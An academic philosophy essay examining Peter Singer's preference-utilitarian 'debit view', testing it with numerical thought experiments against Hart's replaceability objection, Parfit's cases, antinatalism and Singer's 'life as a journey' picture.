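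Suppose a miserable child would have preferences with a total weight of 50, nearly all for pain to stop, and only 5 of that would ever be satisfied. A happy child would have preferences with a total weight of 300, all of them satisfied. The credit account scores the children at minus 40 and plus 300, so it gives the couple a much stronger reason to have the happy child than to avoid having the miserable one. The debit view scores them at minus 45 and zero, and not having a child also scores zero. On this view, the couple have a reason not to conceive the miserable child and no reason either way about the happy one, as most people already believe.

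The debit view counts the preferences of both possible children. It doesn't dismiss the happy child's preferences because nobody has them yet, which would be a reason to dismiss the miserable child's too. It treats the two cases differently because only unsatisfied preferences go on the ledger. If the couple have the miserable child, someone will have unsatisfied preferences, whereas if they don't have the happy child, nobody will.

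The debit view matches common opinion exactly only for a child who gets everything she wants. A real child who is happy overall will still have some unsatisfied preferences and end slightly below zero, which exposes Singer to the charge of antinatalism.

Singer also uses the ledger to explain Parfit's case of the two women. One is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the foetus has a defect that will seriously reduce the child's quality of life, though its life will still be worth living. She can prevent this by taking a harmless pill. The other woman isn't pregnant yet. She has a temporary condition that would give any child she conceived now the same defect, and she can avoid it by waiting three months. Suppose the first woman doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait. Parfit thinks both do wrong, and Singer thinks they do equal wrong.

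The first woman's child can complain that she would have been better off if her mother had taken the pill, but the second woman's child can't, because if her mother had waited, a different child would have been born. The prior-existence view can therefore explain only what the first woman did wrong. On the ledger, both women do the same thing. If a child with the defect would have 40 unsatisfied preferences and a child without it would have 15, each woman has added 25 for no good reason.

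Singer says the same about climate policy. If we keep burning cheap fuel, different people will meet and have children, so the people of the twenty-third century won't be able to say that a greener policy would have made them better off. But they will have more unsatisfied preferences than the people who would otherwise have lived.

These explanations depend on the worse life also being the one with more unsatisfied preferences. That is likely but not certain, because people adapt. A disabled child who learned to want little, and got it, would score better on the ledger than a healthy child who wanted a great deal and got most of it. The second woman would then have no reason to wait. Parfit was judging how good the children's lives would be, but the ledger measures only their unsatisfied preferences.

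### Swapping your desires for easier ones

So far the package argument has relied on cases involving small desires, such as thirst, and cases involving new people. In a middle case, a person's main desires would change but the person would stay alive. If new satisfied preferences can make up for old unsatisfied ones, then it should be good for people to replace their desires with ones that are easier to satisfy.

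Parfit described a case of this kind in 1984. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is not painful if you satisfy it within an hour, the injections give no pleasure, and you will have a lifetime supply. You would rather not be an addict, but this wish is much weaker than each morning's craving. If the wish has a weight of 5 and each craving 20, then on the credit account you are 15 ahead after the first morning and 7,295 ahead after a year. On the debit view, you remain 5 behind throughout.

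Hardly anyone would accept the offer. This is better evidence for Singer than the thirst case, because it involves thousands of strong desires and no pleasure or discomfort confuses the issue.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a more ambitious case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happy man loves his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, which he would do contentedly for the rest of his life. He would be happier, more of his desires would be satisfied, and he would have no false beliefs about his situation, but he doesn't want to take the pill. The essay argues that taking it would be worse for him because it would be worse by the standards of everything he cares about now, and he would acquire different standards only if he took it.

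Suppose a pill would erase Ada's present preferences and give her exactly the ones Ben would have had. The credit account scores taking the pill at 180 and refusing it at 120. The debit view scores them at minus 110 and minus 15. These are the same numbers as for killing and replacing her, and the essay describes replacement as a more extreme form of the same manipulation, in which nothing of the person's identity survives. People who think Ada should refuse the pill therefore have some reason to doubt the credit account.

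But the debit view gets this result only if Ada's old preferences still count as unsatisfied after she has stopped having them. Suppose a debit disappears when the preference does. The pill then removes her old debits and leaves only the 10 from her new life, which is better than the 15 she would leave unsatisfied by refusing. Killing her would remove them too, so replacing her with Ben would also score minus 10 and be the better option. Singer's whole answer to Hart therefore depends on debits remaining after the preferences are gone.

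Singer can't say that only satisfaction cancels a debit. If a boy wants to be a train driver at seven but not at fifteen, it would be absurd to say that he carries a debit for the rest of his life. But the philosopher Dale Dorsey gives the example of Faith, a pilot who has wanted for years to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to stay a pilot on Earth. Dorsey thinks that taking it would be imprudent and that she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. If lost desires left no debit, she would have no reason to prefer becoming an astronaut to taking the pill.

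Singer could build a rule that separates these cases, because he counts fully informed preferences. The boy has learned more about trains and about himself, and his earlier wish might not have survived that knowledge. Faith's wish would survive it, and so would most of Ada's, since neither a pill nor a killer gives them any reason to want something else. The rule also allows for welcome losses, such as when someone hopelessly in love would be glad to get over it. It will be hard to apply to people who drift out of their old ambitions without learning anything, but at least it doesn't let a killer cancel the debts of unsatisfied preferences by killing the person who holds them.

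A defender of the credit account can reject the pill too. McMahan thinks that acquiring and satisfying new categorical desires makes a person's life better, but only if she stays closely connected to her earlier self through her memories, aims and character. The cellist keeps that connection, but someone who takes Arneson's pill may not. McMahan adds that this condition doesn't apply when we create someone new, such as Ben, because he has no earlier self. So one can consistently hold that the pill would be bad for Ada and that Ben's satisfied preferences would be good.

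The pill case also concerns a slightly different claim from Hart's. Most people think that new satisfactions would not compensate Ada herself, but Hart never suggested that Ben's life would. He said that a theory which adds up everybody's satisfied preferences has to count Ben's along with hers, regardless of who gains or loses. To answer Hart with the pill case, Singer has to hold that nothing makes an outcome better except meeting preferences that somebody has anyway.

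## Whether a better-satisfied successor cancels the debit

Hart asked why Ben's satisfied preferences could not outweigh Ada's wish to live, and Singer answered that satisfying them only cancels debits that Ben himself brings. Outweighing a loss is different from cancelling it, and a successor might make up for a killing in other ways too. Suppose that Ada, besides wanting to go on living, wants the derelict library in her town to reopen. Someone kills her, and Ben comes to exist as a result. He might then raise the total in any of four ways:

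- He could *cancel* part of Ada's debit by reopening the library, which would satisfy a preference that she held herself.
- He could *compensate* for the killing if his life added a credit as large as the loss. Ada still wouldn't get what she wanted, but the total would be no lower than if she had lived.
- He could *outweigh* the loss if his life added a larger credit, which would make the total higher.
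- He could *prevent* worse debits, for example by becoming a surgeon and treating people whose wish to recover would otherwise have failed.

All of this requires Ben's life to be a result of the killing. According to *Against Animal Replaceability*, an essay on utilitarianism and the killing of animals, a good can compensate for a harm only if both are consequences of the same act. If a man murders Ada on Monday and on Tuesday decides to have a child he could have had anyway, the child's happiness doesn't count in favour of the murder. Real cases often don't meet this condition. Killing a pig doesn't by itself produce another, because the farmer still has to decide to breed one.

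Who gains also matters. Delon distinguishes cases where the victim gains overall, because a good life makes up for an early death, from cases where the world gains even though the victim loses. Meat eaters can claim that a pig on a good farm gains overall, because the farm that kills it also gave it life. Nobody can claim this about Ada, who doesn't owe her existence to her killer and gets nothing from Ben's life. The claim is weak even when the victim does owe her existence to the people who harm her. The philosopher Stephen Clark, commenting on Singer's extract, pointed out that slaves born in a household owed their existence to their parents' enslavement, but that it doesn't follow that they should stay slaves.

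### The best life Ben could have

Suppose Ben satisfies all of his preferences, which have a total weight of 300, instead of leaving 10 unsatisfied as before. This is the best life possible on the debit view, and it adds exactly zero. Ada's 100 stay unsatisfied, so the total is minus 100 if Ben replaces her, compared with minus 15 if she lives. Ten thousand successors like Ben would still leave the total at minus 100, so they can't compensate for Ada's debit, however satisfied they are.

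If the debit view is right, then, Singer has a complete answer to Hart's question, but the answer has a strange implication. Creating an ordinary Ben, who leaves 10 of his preferences unsatisfied, lowers the total to minus 110, so a killer who wanted to keep the total as high as possible would do better to kill Ada and create nobody.

The answer also doesn't depend on any special regard for Ada as an individual. David Sztybel, another commentator on Singer's extract, asked why the uniqueness of preferences should matter to people who think that the uniqueness of happy experiences does not. On the debit view, it doesn't matter. If Ben already existed and wanted to live as much as Ada does, his wish would count as much as hers. The only thing that protects Ada from being replaced by a merely possible Ben is the claim that a satisfied preference leaves no credit.

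### Bernstein's clone

In a discussion of Singer's extract on the website of the National Humanities Center (2011), an American research institute, some commentators returned to Hart's question. The philosopher Mark Bernstein asked Singer to imagine a replacement who is "virtually my clone". The clone can come into existence only after Bernstein's death, and will satisfy more preferences than Bernstein would have if he had lived. Bernstein asked what impartial reason a preference utilitarian who accepts the total view could have for not choosing the clone. If there was none, he thought, preference utilitarians were not much better off than hedonists.

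Singer replied that the clone's preferences only open a "notional debit", which closes when the clone satisfies them. It makes no difference that the clone will satisfy more preferences than Bernstein would have satisfied. Singer gave Hart the same reply, and it follows from the debit view.

Singer added that he could not see why it should matter that the successor is a clone rather than someone with different genes. Bernstein had said only that he included this detail to head off the reply to Hart. He may have been thinking of a successor who wants the same things. Hart's successor brings *new* preferences, but a double of Bernstein, alike in mind as well as body, would want the same book finished and the same friends to do well. By finishing the book, the double would satisfy his own preference and might also satisfy Bernstein's.

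The double would still be someone else. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* includes a thought experiment that helps show this. Suppose there is a perfect replica of me, and then my former particles form another on a distant planet. I can't be identical to both, and if I am either one, it is more plausibly the one on the distant planet. So when Bernstein's double survives, Bernstein's wish to survive is still not satisfied. The double can satisfy only the preferences Bernstein had about the rest of the world.

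### Finishing what the dead person wanted done

Bernard Williams called preferences of this kind "non-I" desires, as McMahan explains in his 1992 paper, and noted that death does not necessarily frustrate them. Suppose they make up 40 of Ada's 100. She wants the library to reopen, her sister's business to survive and somebody to record the songs her grandmother knew. Ben makes all of this happen and also satisfies every preference of his own. Ada's debit falls to 60, and the total after the killing is minus 60 instead of minus 100.

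Singer would find it hard to reject this result. His reply to Hart works only if Ada's debit outlasts her. If a preference can remain unsatisfied after the person who held it has died, surely someone can also satisfy it after her death. He might doubt that a library can do Ada any good once she is dead, and drop such preferences from the ledger, but then her debit would have been 60 from the start.

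Ada's sister or a stranger could reopen the library just as well as Ben. Her killer could too, and he would then reduce the debit from his own crime. What Ben does for Ada's projects counts because she wanted it done, however good or bad his own life is.

Many preferences that seem as if anybody could satisfy them can't be satisfied without the person who holds them. The father in McMahan's example wants to see his children grow up and to finish writing his book. If his children grow up without him and a colleague completes the book, he gets neither of the things he wanted. A successor could probably take over only a fairly small share of most people's preferences.

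With Ada's figures, the killing has the better result only if Ben satisfies more than 85 of her 100. A successor may be able to satisfy close to that share of some people's preferences. Suppose Clara has devoted her life to fighting malaria. Her wish for the disease to be eradicated, whether or not she is alive to see it, has a weight of 90, and everything else she wants, including to go on living, has a weight of 10. If she lives, she will get the other things, but malaria will persist. If she dies, a more gifted successor will come to exist and end it. Her survival scores minus 90 and her death minus 10. On the debit view, then, killing and replacing people is most likely to have a good result when they care least about themselves.

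Singer could answer that, if those weights are right, Clara would give her life for the cause, so the killer does only what she would have chosen. That reply is fair but incomplete, because most people who would die for a cause also want to decide for themselves whether and when to do it, and a killer who doesn't ask overrides that wish. Singer can enter the wish on the ledger like any other preference, but then it will protect Clara only if it is strong enough to change the sum.

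### What Singer told Francis

The philosopher Leslie Francis objected that Singer had not explained how the debit view works. She accepted that a killing leaves a debit that a new life does not cancel. But she argued that because utilitarians add up gains and losses, greater satisfactions elsewhere should be able to outweigh a debit even if they can't cancel it. Otherwise debits would have a kind of absolute weight, which she found implausible. She thought this left Hart's question open.

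Singer agreed with her that credits can outweigh debits. In the reply published by the National Humanities Center, he explained that he had claimed only that the debit of killing a being with preferences about its future "is not balanced simply by bringing another being into existence" whose life will be as good. He thought this was enough to defeat the argument for replacing animals raised for food, but acknowledged that it did not rule out killing one being because another with a "much better life" would take its place.

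This is difficult to reconcile with Singer's reply to Bernstein, in whose example the successor was also better off than the man he replaced. Singer treated that improvement as irrelevant because satisfying a new preference can only cancel the debit that preference created. According to the extract, the thwarting of existing preferences is not "something that can be outweighed by creating ...". If a new life can never score above zero, a much better life does no more to outweigh a killing than a slightly better one. Both replies can be right only if the credits he mentioned to Francis come from something other than the new being's satisfied preferences.

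Credits might come from people who exist anyway. When someone satisfies a preference they already hold, the total rises, and one could loosely call that a credit. This would explain how killing one person to save five might be justified, but not why it matters how good the successor's life is, which is what Singer's concession to Francis was about.

Another source might be the successor's categorical desires, the ones that give people a reason to go on living. McMahan suggested in 1992 that satisfying these desires adds something good. On his proposal, satisfying a conditional desire, such as the desire to scratch an itch, adds nothing, though frustrating it counts against a life.

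McMahan proposed this to deal with Parfit's case of the drug that creates a craving every morning. He treats the craving as a conditional desire, so even a lifetime of satisfied cravings adds nothing and gives no reason to accept the addiction. This weakens some of Singer's best evidence, because the addict's case may show only that satisfied cravings leave no credit, not that satisfied preferences in general leave none. Someone can refuse the drug and still believe that a happy marriage or a finished symphony makes a life better.

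The proposal would also make Ada replaceable again. Suppose categorical desires account for 105 of the 135 that she would satisfy by living, and for 230 of the 290 that Ben would satisfy. Her survival then scores 90 (105 minus 15), while killing her and creating Ben scores 120 (230 minus 110). Singer could not have had this in mind when he answered Francis, because he would then have had to tell Bernstein that the clone's satisfied preferences do count.

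That leaves goods that don't depend on preferences, such as happiness. In his reply to Bernstein, Singer said he had become more open to the idea that some things are good regardless of what anyone currently prefers. If he meant credits of this kind, the two replies are consistent, because the clone's happiness may add a good deal of value even though his satisfied preferences add none.

Singer's argument may have relied partly on pleasure all along. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* criticizes his 1993 account of working up an appetite. Singer wrote that whether to do so depends on whether the experience as a whole will be desirable. That sounds more like classical utilitarianism than a view about preferences, and Persson found it hard to reconcile with the debit view.

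### An equal successor and a better one

Singer doesn't need the debit view to make his limited point to Francis that a successor whose life is merely as good is not enough. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's position in "Singer on Killing Animals", a chapter in a 2015 collection, shows why. According to *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Sebo's review of the collection, Kagan thinks the total view is more plausible than its rivals and accepts that it seems to make "mere animals", his term for animals with no interests directed at the future, replaceable. But he argues that preference utilitarians can accept this about mere animals without accepting it about persons.

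We can check that this is possible by returning to the credit account, on which satisfied preferences do count. Suppose a successor, Cleo, will have a life exactly as good as the rest of Ada's would have been. Cleo will satisfy preferences with a weight of 135 and leave 15 unsatisfied, so she adds 120, just as Ada would have done by living. But killing Ada also leaves her existing preferences unsatisfied, which subtracts 100. The total is 20 with Cleo, against 120 if Ada lives.

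By contrast, if a pig has no preferences about its future, a farmer who kills it in its sleep leaves no preference unsatisfied. If the rest of its life would have added 50 to the total and the next pig's life adds 50, the next pig makes up for the loss of the first.

When a person dies, she misses the satisfactions that lay ahead, and the preferences she already holds go unsatisfied. A successor with an equally good life makes up only for the missed satisfactions. This is a real difference between persons and merely conscious beings, and it may be all Singer needs for his argument about farms, where one animal's life is much like the next.

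The credit account doesn't protect Ada from a better successor. Killing her lowers the total by 220 in all, so replacing her with anyone who adds more than that raises it. Ben adds 280, and two Cleos together add 240. Zuolo objects to Singer that someone's stronger preferences might require another person's death. This objection also applies to the position Sebo attributes to Kagan, if we read it as defending persons against every possible successor, not only equally good ones. The debit view gives Singer a stronger defence here, because no successor could make up for Ada's death by living well.

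### Overriding someone who can't be replaced

Even a complete answer to Hart would not make killing wrong in every case. Zuolo, following Suzanne Uniacke, points out that a person may be irreplaceable and still be overridden. A museum director may believe that no other picture could replace the museum's Vermeer and still let it burn to save a guard. She would do this because she thinks the guard matters more, not because she thinks he is a substitute for the picture.

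Ben can help to override Ada in this way without adding any credit of his own. Suppose he becomes the surgeon, and without him people who will exist in any case would be left with unsatisfied preferences of weight 200. Ada's survival now scores minus 215, because those patients go untreated, while killing her and creating the ordinary Ben scores minus 110. Even if Ben had a bad life that left his own preferences of weight 100 unsatisfied, killing Ada would score minus 200, which is still better than minus 215.

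The people who gain may simply want Ben to exist. Singer mentions a couple who believe they could care for another child only if their severely disabled infant died. He cites such decisions to show that arguments about replacement have practical uses. In his view the infant is not yet a person, but preference utilitarians would have to reason the same way about a person, such as a frail aunt who needs all the couple's time. The couple want a child now, so their preference is already on the ledger, and it will go unsatisfied if the aunt lives. Other people's preference for a successor can therefore count against the person he would succeed, even though the successor's own preferences can't.

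In Frey's example, millions of people want you dead, and no successor replaces you. He granted that another, happier life would not compensate for your thwarted wish to live. He claimed to wipe out the debit "not by compensation, but by taking desires seriously", including everybody else's. If 200 strangers each have a wish of weight 1 that Ada die, her survival scores minus 215 and her death minus 100. The debit view does not protect her here, because the strangers' preferences already exist.

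Singer's reply, that we do best to ignore sadistic desires in everyday decisions, is the kind of explanation Frey had asked for. Frey had noticed that people leave a rapist's desire out altogether, rather than discounting it at some rate that always happens to favour the victim, and he wanted to know what entitles a preference utilitarian to leave it out.

A policy of ignoring cruel desires answers the objection in cases of cruelty, at least where the policy is in force. But the surgeon's patients want to get well and the couple want a child. These wishes aren't cruel, and any sensible policy would give them weight. Singer can add that a society that killed people for such purposes would be frightened and dangerous, so its laws should forbid such killing. This is a strong argument against a public practice, but Zuolo thinks utilitarians still face the old difficulty, since a secret killing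 frightens nobody.

### When her own future counts against her

Ada's death might also score better than her survival because of the preferences she herself would go on to form. In the original example, her later life adds only 5 to the debit. In a longer and fuller life, she might form later preferences with a total weight of 950 and satisfy nine-tenths of them, the same proportion as with her present ones. That would leave 95 unsatisfied, in addition to the 10 from her present preferences that would have failed anyway. Her survival would then score minus 105, while killing her would still score minus 100.

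So the debit view favours killing Ada. The result would be the same if Ben satisfied all his preferences or if she had no successor. Almost everyone would call Ada's future enviable, and it scores 840 on the credit account, but the debit view counts only the 95 that she would leave unsatisfied and ignores the 855 that she would satisfy.

Singer does not state a general condition for when a killing improves the total, but one follows directly from the formula V = −U. Let

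- P be the weight of all the preferences that Ada holds now,
- E the part of P that will go unsatisfied even if she lives,
- N the weight of later preferences that she would form and fail to satisfy,
- C the part of P that other people satisfy for her after her death,
- B the weight of the unsatisfied preferences that a successor brings, and
- O the weight of other people's preferences that would go unsatisfied if she lived but not if she died, less any for which the reverse is true.

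The killing then gives the higher total whenever

E + N + O > P − C + B

For Ada's long life, the left side is 105 and the right side is 100. If Ben also fulfils the 40 of her preferences that concern her projects, the right side drops to 60, and the killing gives the better outcome once her later frustrations exceed 50.

B can't fall below zero, so a successor never helps to justify a killing by getting what he wants. He can help only by satisfying Ada's preferences, which raises C, or other people's, which raises O. This vindicates what Singer said to Bernstein. But N has no upper limit. It tends to grow with the years a person has left and with the range of things she will come to care about, which are normally the reasons for thinking that an early death is a great misfortune. Children are the least protected, because most of what they will ever want and fail to get still lies ahead of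 them.

Singer could avoid this by ignoring preferences that Ada hasn't formed yet, which would amount to a prior-existence view about preferences. But if an act's effect on which preferences come to exist doesn't count, then it doesn't count against conceiving the miserable child either, and Singer adopted the ledger partly to explain why conceiving that child is wrong.

A more promising repair would be to score Ada's life by what she wants for it as a whole. Parfit distinguished between *local* desires, for particular things within a life, and *global* desires, about what sort of life to have. McMahan describes an example of Parfit's in which adding up the local desires gives the wrong answer. One future is of normal length and full of intense satisfactions. In the other, each day has only slightly more satisfaction than frustration, but there are so many days that the sum is larger. Most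 people would prefer the first, and McMahan agrees that this preference is a better guide than the sum to which life is better.

The same correction applies to Ada's case. If she learned that she would one day want many things she couldn't have, she would probably still want to live. If the ledger records only global preferences, killing her thwarts a very strong wish, and her later disappointments can't outweigh it because they aren't entered separately. Ben still can't make up for her death, since satisfying his wish for his own life would add zero.

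This seems the best version of Singer's view, but how well it protects someone depends on whether she has such a wish and how strong it is. A ten-year-old knows that she wants to go on living, but she has hardly any view about the sixty years of adult life that make up most of what she would lose by dying. Singer could ask what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking calmly. But to be fully informed, she would have to understand what it is like to have a career or a long marriage and to be disappointed in them, and a child who understood this would no longer have a child's preferences.

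## The objection that every life ends in debt, and the picture of life as a journey

Over his life, Ben forms preferences with a total weight of 300 and satisfies 290 of it. Most people would be happy with that. On the debit view, the satisfied 290 adds nothing and the unsatisfied 10 counts against him, so his life scores minus 10. Not creating him would have scored zero. The debit view therefore implies that creating Ben would have made things slightly worse even if Ada had never been in danger.

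Like Ben, nearly everyone dies still wanting something, so nearly every life ends with a debit. Singer himself draws the conclusion that "it would have been better if none of us had been born", and calls this the one serious objection to his account of preferences. *Antinatalism* is the view that bringing anyone into existence is wrong, or always a change for the worse. Most people would reject the debit view rather than accept antinatalism.

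### How strong the charge is

Singer's debit view gives a couple a reason not to create a happy child, unless the child will get everything she wants. Singer wanted the view to imply only that they have no reason to create her.

The reason is weak, and the couple's own wishes can outweigh it. If Ben's parents' wish for a child has a weight of 30, staying childless leaves a debit of 30, while having Ben leaves a debit of only 10. On the debit view, most couples who badly want children may therefore have them. But Ben may well grow up to want a child as much as his parents did. If he has none, the family's debit comes to 40, which is worse than the 30 if his parents had stayed childless. If he has one, that child will add another 10 and may want children in turn. Unless some generation soon stops wanting children, the family ends up with a larger debit than if the first couple had stayed childless.

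Antinatalism doesn't in general imply that we should kill people who already exist, because killing them would thwart what they want. But the debit view leads to antinatalism for the same reason that it supports killing Ada when she has a long and full life ahead of her. Its ledger records what people fail to get but not what they do get.

Singer allows that a preference utilitarian could accept the conclusion that a universe without any sentient life is as good as one full of flourishing people, and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our offspring. Such an instinct could well distort our judgement. But the debit view implies that the lifeless universe would be better, not just as good, if a single desire went unsatisfied among billions of otherwise perfect lives.

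### A passing mark for lives

In the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer concluded that the ledger was inadequate as it stood. To save it, he considered setting a level of satisfaction, short of complete, that would offset the debit of creating someone. He suggested the level below which a life stops being worth living from the point of view of the person living it. Ben, who satisfies 290 out of 300, would be well above that level. Singer admitted that the solution seemed "a little ad hoc", but he thought a plausible version of preference utilitarianism might be able to include it.

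A passing mark raises the problem of how to score the lives above it. If a life gains value the further it rises above the mark, then Ben's life is a credit that can outweigh the loss of Ada's, and Hart's objection succeeds. If every life above the mark scores zero, Ben's life can't outweigh the loss of Ada's, but Singer can no longer explain why Parfit's second woman should have waited before conceiving. Either child she might have would have a life worth living and so score zero, even though one would have 40 preferences left unsatisfied and the other only 15.

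Singer cannot consistently say both that creating either child is exactly as good as creating nobody and that creating the healthier child is better. If each option is exactly as good as creating nobody, the two are exactly as good as each other.

### Why nobody could be well off

The argument for antinatalism depends on people having unsatisfied preferences, so it wouldn't apply to Ben if he satisfied all 300 of his. McMahan raises an objection that would apply even then. If having a desire is a lack and satisfying it only fills the lack, then satisfaction can at most return people to a neutral state, and nobody can be well off. And because some desires always go unsatisfied, nobody's life could be worth living.

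McMahan supports this by pointing out that we start life with no desires and acquire conditional ones before categorical ones. Categorical desires give us reasons to go on living. If only preferences matter, and acquiring and satisfying categorical desires did us no good, then nothing else could. He concludes that a plausible preference utilitarianism has to treat the whole process of forming and satisfying such a desire as a benefit to the person.

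A defender of the debit view might compare being well off to being healthy. Perhaps health is only the absence of illness, but nobody infers from this that there are no healthy people. Similarly, a person would be well off if she had few unmet wants. This reply is reasonable as long as we are comparing people whose wants are unmet to different degrees.

It works less well when neither person lacks anything. Imagine a woman who has only ever wanted a warm room and regular meals, and has always had them. Another woman wanted a lifelong friendship and a career finding out how bats navigate, and got both. The debit view scores both lives at zero. Yet hardly anyone choosing between these lives for a newborn daughter would be indifferent, even though two people with nothing wrong with them may be equally healthy. The debit view can't accommodate the thought that the second woman has more in her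 life, because it treats her larger wants as larger risks that happened to turn out well.

McMahan then argues that if it is good for an existing person to form and satisfy a new desire, it should also be good to create a person who will do so. This step would make Ben's satisfactions count against Ada's loss, but it is less secure than the rest of the argument. The woman who studies bats is better off than she would have been without that interest, but Ben isn't better off than if he had never existed, because there would have been no Ben to be worse off. McMahan accepts this and still holds that we have a reason to create people who will be well off. Someone could agree with him about existing people and disagree about new ones, but not merely because new people don't exist yet, since that reason would also rule out any objection to conceiving the miserable child.

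### What the thirst example leaves out

McMahan concedes that the debit view is correct for conditional desires such as thirst, but objects that Singer generalises from them. Appetites such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire are a poor guide to the desires that give a life its direction.

Suppose the offer instead involves a desire of the other sort. You will acquire a strong wish to restore an old wooden boat, spend six years on it, and be certain to succeed. Some people would accept. If asked why, they would probably say they like working with their hands or could do with a project. Singer would point out that the new desire serves a preference they already had.

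But he could say this about anyone who accepts such an offer, because people can only decide with the preferences they have at the time. If everyone's reasons for accepting a new desire come from older desires, their choices can't show whether a new satisfied desire has value of its own. Asking people afterwards produces the opposite bias. The boat's owner will be delighted when it is in the water, but she will be judging by a preference she has only because she accepted the offer. Singer's package argument therefore supports the ledger less than it seems to, and the gratitude of people who have found new interests doesn't refute the ledger either.

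### Wanting to have new desires

McMahan's point that people need new aims as they achieve their old ones raises another difficulty for Singer. On the debit view, a woman who at forty had achieved everything she ever wanted, and wanted nothing more, would be in the best possible condition, but her friends would more likely think she was depressed.

Singer could naturally reply that people in her position want to find new interests, or want to go on having a good life. McMahan answers that this reply empties the theory of content and replaces it with a different one without acknowledging it, since a good life must then consist in something besides satisfying one's particular desires.

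His answer is more convincing about the wish for a good life than about the wish for new interests. The second wish can go on the ledger like any other preference, but satisfying it can then increase the total debit. Suppose the woman's wish for new interests has a weight of 20. She takes up astronomy and Portuguese, forms preferences with a total weight of 100, and satisfies 70 of that. The remaining debit of 30 is larger than the 20 she would have had if she had stayed bored. On the debit view, she should satisfy a wish for new interests only if it is stronger than all the disappointments they will bring. Few people who found an absorbing hobby at forty would accept that condition.

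McMahan adds that the effort of pursuing an aim is often part of what makes a life good, and he supports this by quoting Russell on rich people who get everything without effort and are still unhappy. McMahan remarks that the passage could have been aimed at Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist whom Singer mentions in defending the debit view. Schopenhauer thought that wanting is painful and that getting what one wants soon leads to boredom.

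The force of this objection depends on when an unsatisfied preference counts as a debit. If it counts against a life for every day it goes unsatisfied, the best life would be one in which every wish came true at once, like that of Russell's rich man who can gratify every whim. Singer can avoid this result by counting only preferences that are never satisfied, as the formula V = −U does. A mountaineer who takes twenty years to reach a summit would then end with no debit.

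Even so, her twenty years of effort count for nothing. Singer can reply that she wanted to climb the mountain and would have refused a lift in a helicopter, so the climbing was part of what she wanted. This reply works for mountaineers, but not for a researcher who spends the best years of her life looking for a cure and would gladly have taken it from a stranger on the first day. The search was good for her even though she didn't want it for its own sake.

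### The trek to the monastery

Singer gave effort a central place in a different picture of life in his 1987 essay "Life's Uncertain Voyage", written for a volume honouring the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. He offered this picture as an alternative to the ledger in the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics*. In this picture, self-conscious beings are travellers on a long and uncertain journey, and at each stage they have put some hope, time and effort into reaching their goals.

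Singer illustrated this with a trip to Nepal. Suppose he is thinking of trekking to Thyangboche Monastery, near the foot of Everest, and the government bans tourists to protect the environment. If he has only been daydreaming about the trip, he will be slightly disappointed. He will be much more disappointed if he has arranged leave and bought a nonrefundable ticket, and even more so if he has already walked most of the way.

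Singer compared ending a life to cutting a journey short. If a couple decide not to have a child, no journey begins, and nobody has made plans that are then frustrated. As a person sets goals and works towards them, killing her becomes more seriously wrong. Late in life, when she has done most of what she might have done or is no longer likely to do it, her death may again be less of a tragedy. On this view, how bad a killing is depends on how much the victim has put into her life without yet getting it back.

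In one way, the journey view clearly improves on the debit view. A trek can be a success even if the traveller misses a temple along the way, so Ben's unsatisfied 10 doesn't make it a pity that he was born. Ada has invested nothing in desires she hasn't formed yet, so the disappointments they would have brought no longer count in favour of killing her.

Singer also used the picture of life as a journey to explain why it is wrong to conceive the miserable child, whose journey can only end in frustration. Similarly, each of Parfit's two women sends out a traveller with worse prospects than one she could have sent instead. Singer added that we have no obligation to send out more travellers merely because they would do well. But if a hopeless journey is a reason against creating someone, why isn't a promising journey a reason in favour? The debit view explains the difference by counting only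 unsatisfied preferences. On the journey picture, Singer can say that a possible happy child has made no plans that we would thwart by not creating her, but neither has a possible miserable child.

The Nepal example also relies partly on how the traveller feels. He is more upset at having to turn back on the trail than at giving up a daydream, but a traveller who dies on the trail isn't upset at all, so Singer needs the wasted effort to be bad whether or not anybody feels bad about it. Lockwood's view that an early death makes earlier preparations pointless supports him. But Singer's non-refundable ticket is close to a textbook sunk cost, one that can't be recovered and that economists tell us to ignore when deciding what to do next. If two novelists are each a month from finishing equally good books, one after ten years of work and the other after one, it isn't obvious that killing the slower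 writer would be ten times as bad.

### Two lots of striving for one lot of fulfilment

Singer objects to replacing persons because it wastes effort. If someone kills a person halfway through her journey and creates a successor who completes a similar one, two people have striven but only one has reached the goal. If the killer had left her alone, she could have reached the goal herself, and no one's striving would have been wasted. Merely conscious beings don't strive towards distant goals, so killing one and creating another wastes no such effort.

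The argument avoids the worry about sunk costs because part of the waste lies in the future. Suppose that reaching Ada's goals takes effort with a weight of 50 and is worth 80. She has already put in 40. If she lives, she has 10 left to do, so the rest of her journey is worth 80 minus 10, or 70. A successor with a similar journey has to start from the beginning, so his is worth 80 minus 50, or 30. The difference of 40 is the effort that Ada has already made and her successor would have to make again. A builder who has finished four-fifths of a house has the same reason not to knock it down and build an identical one next door, even if he doesn't care about the money he has spent.

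So far Singer has a good case against replacing someone with an equal successor. Now suppose the successor's journey is far more successful, worth 200 for the same effort. The result depends on how we count effort and fulfilment, and the metaphor allows at least three ways of doing so. In the first two columns we count everything from the killing onwards, and in the last we count effort that nobody repays.

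| | Effort is a cost, fulfilment a gain | Effort and fulfilment are both gains | Fulfilment only repays effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada lives | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 0 |
| Similar successor | 80 − 50 = 30 | 80 + 50 = 130 | −40 |
| Far more successful successor | 200 − 50 = 150 | 200 + 50 = 250 | −40 |

If effort counts as a loss and fulfilment as a gain, it would be wrong to replace Ada with someone similar, but not with someone whose fulfilment is worth more than 120. Hart could restate his objection by asking why one long and successful journey shouldn't outweigh an interrupted one.

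If Russell and McMahan are right that striving is often part of a good life, replacement looks even better, because two lots of striving are then better than one and even the similar successor comes out ahead of Ada. McMahan's point about striving therefore damages the journey argument as well as the ledger. Singer is right to count effort as a loss where it is mere drudgery, and few people would want to sit their exams twice. But people often mind the work least in the pursuits they care about most.

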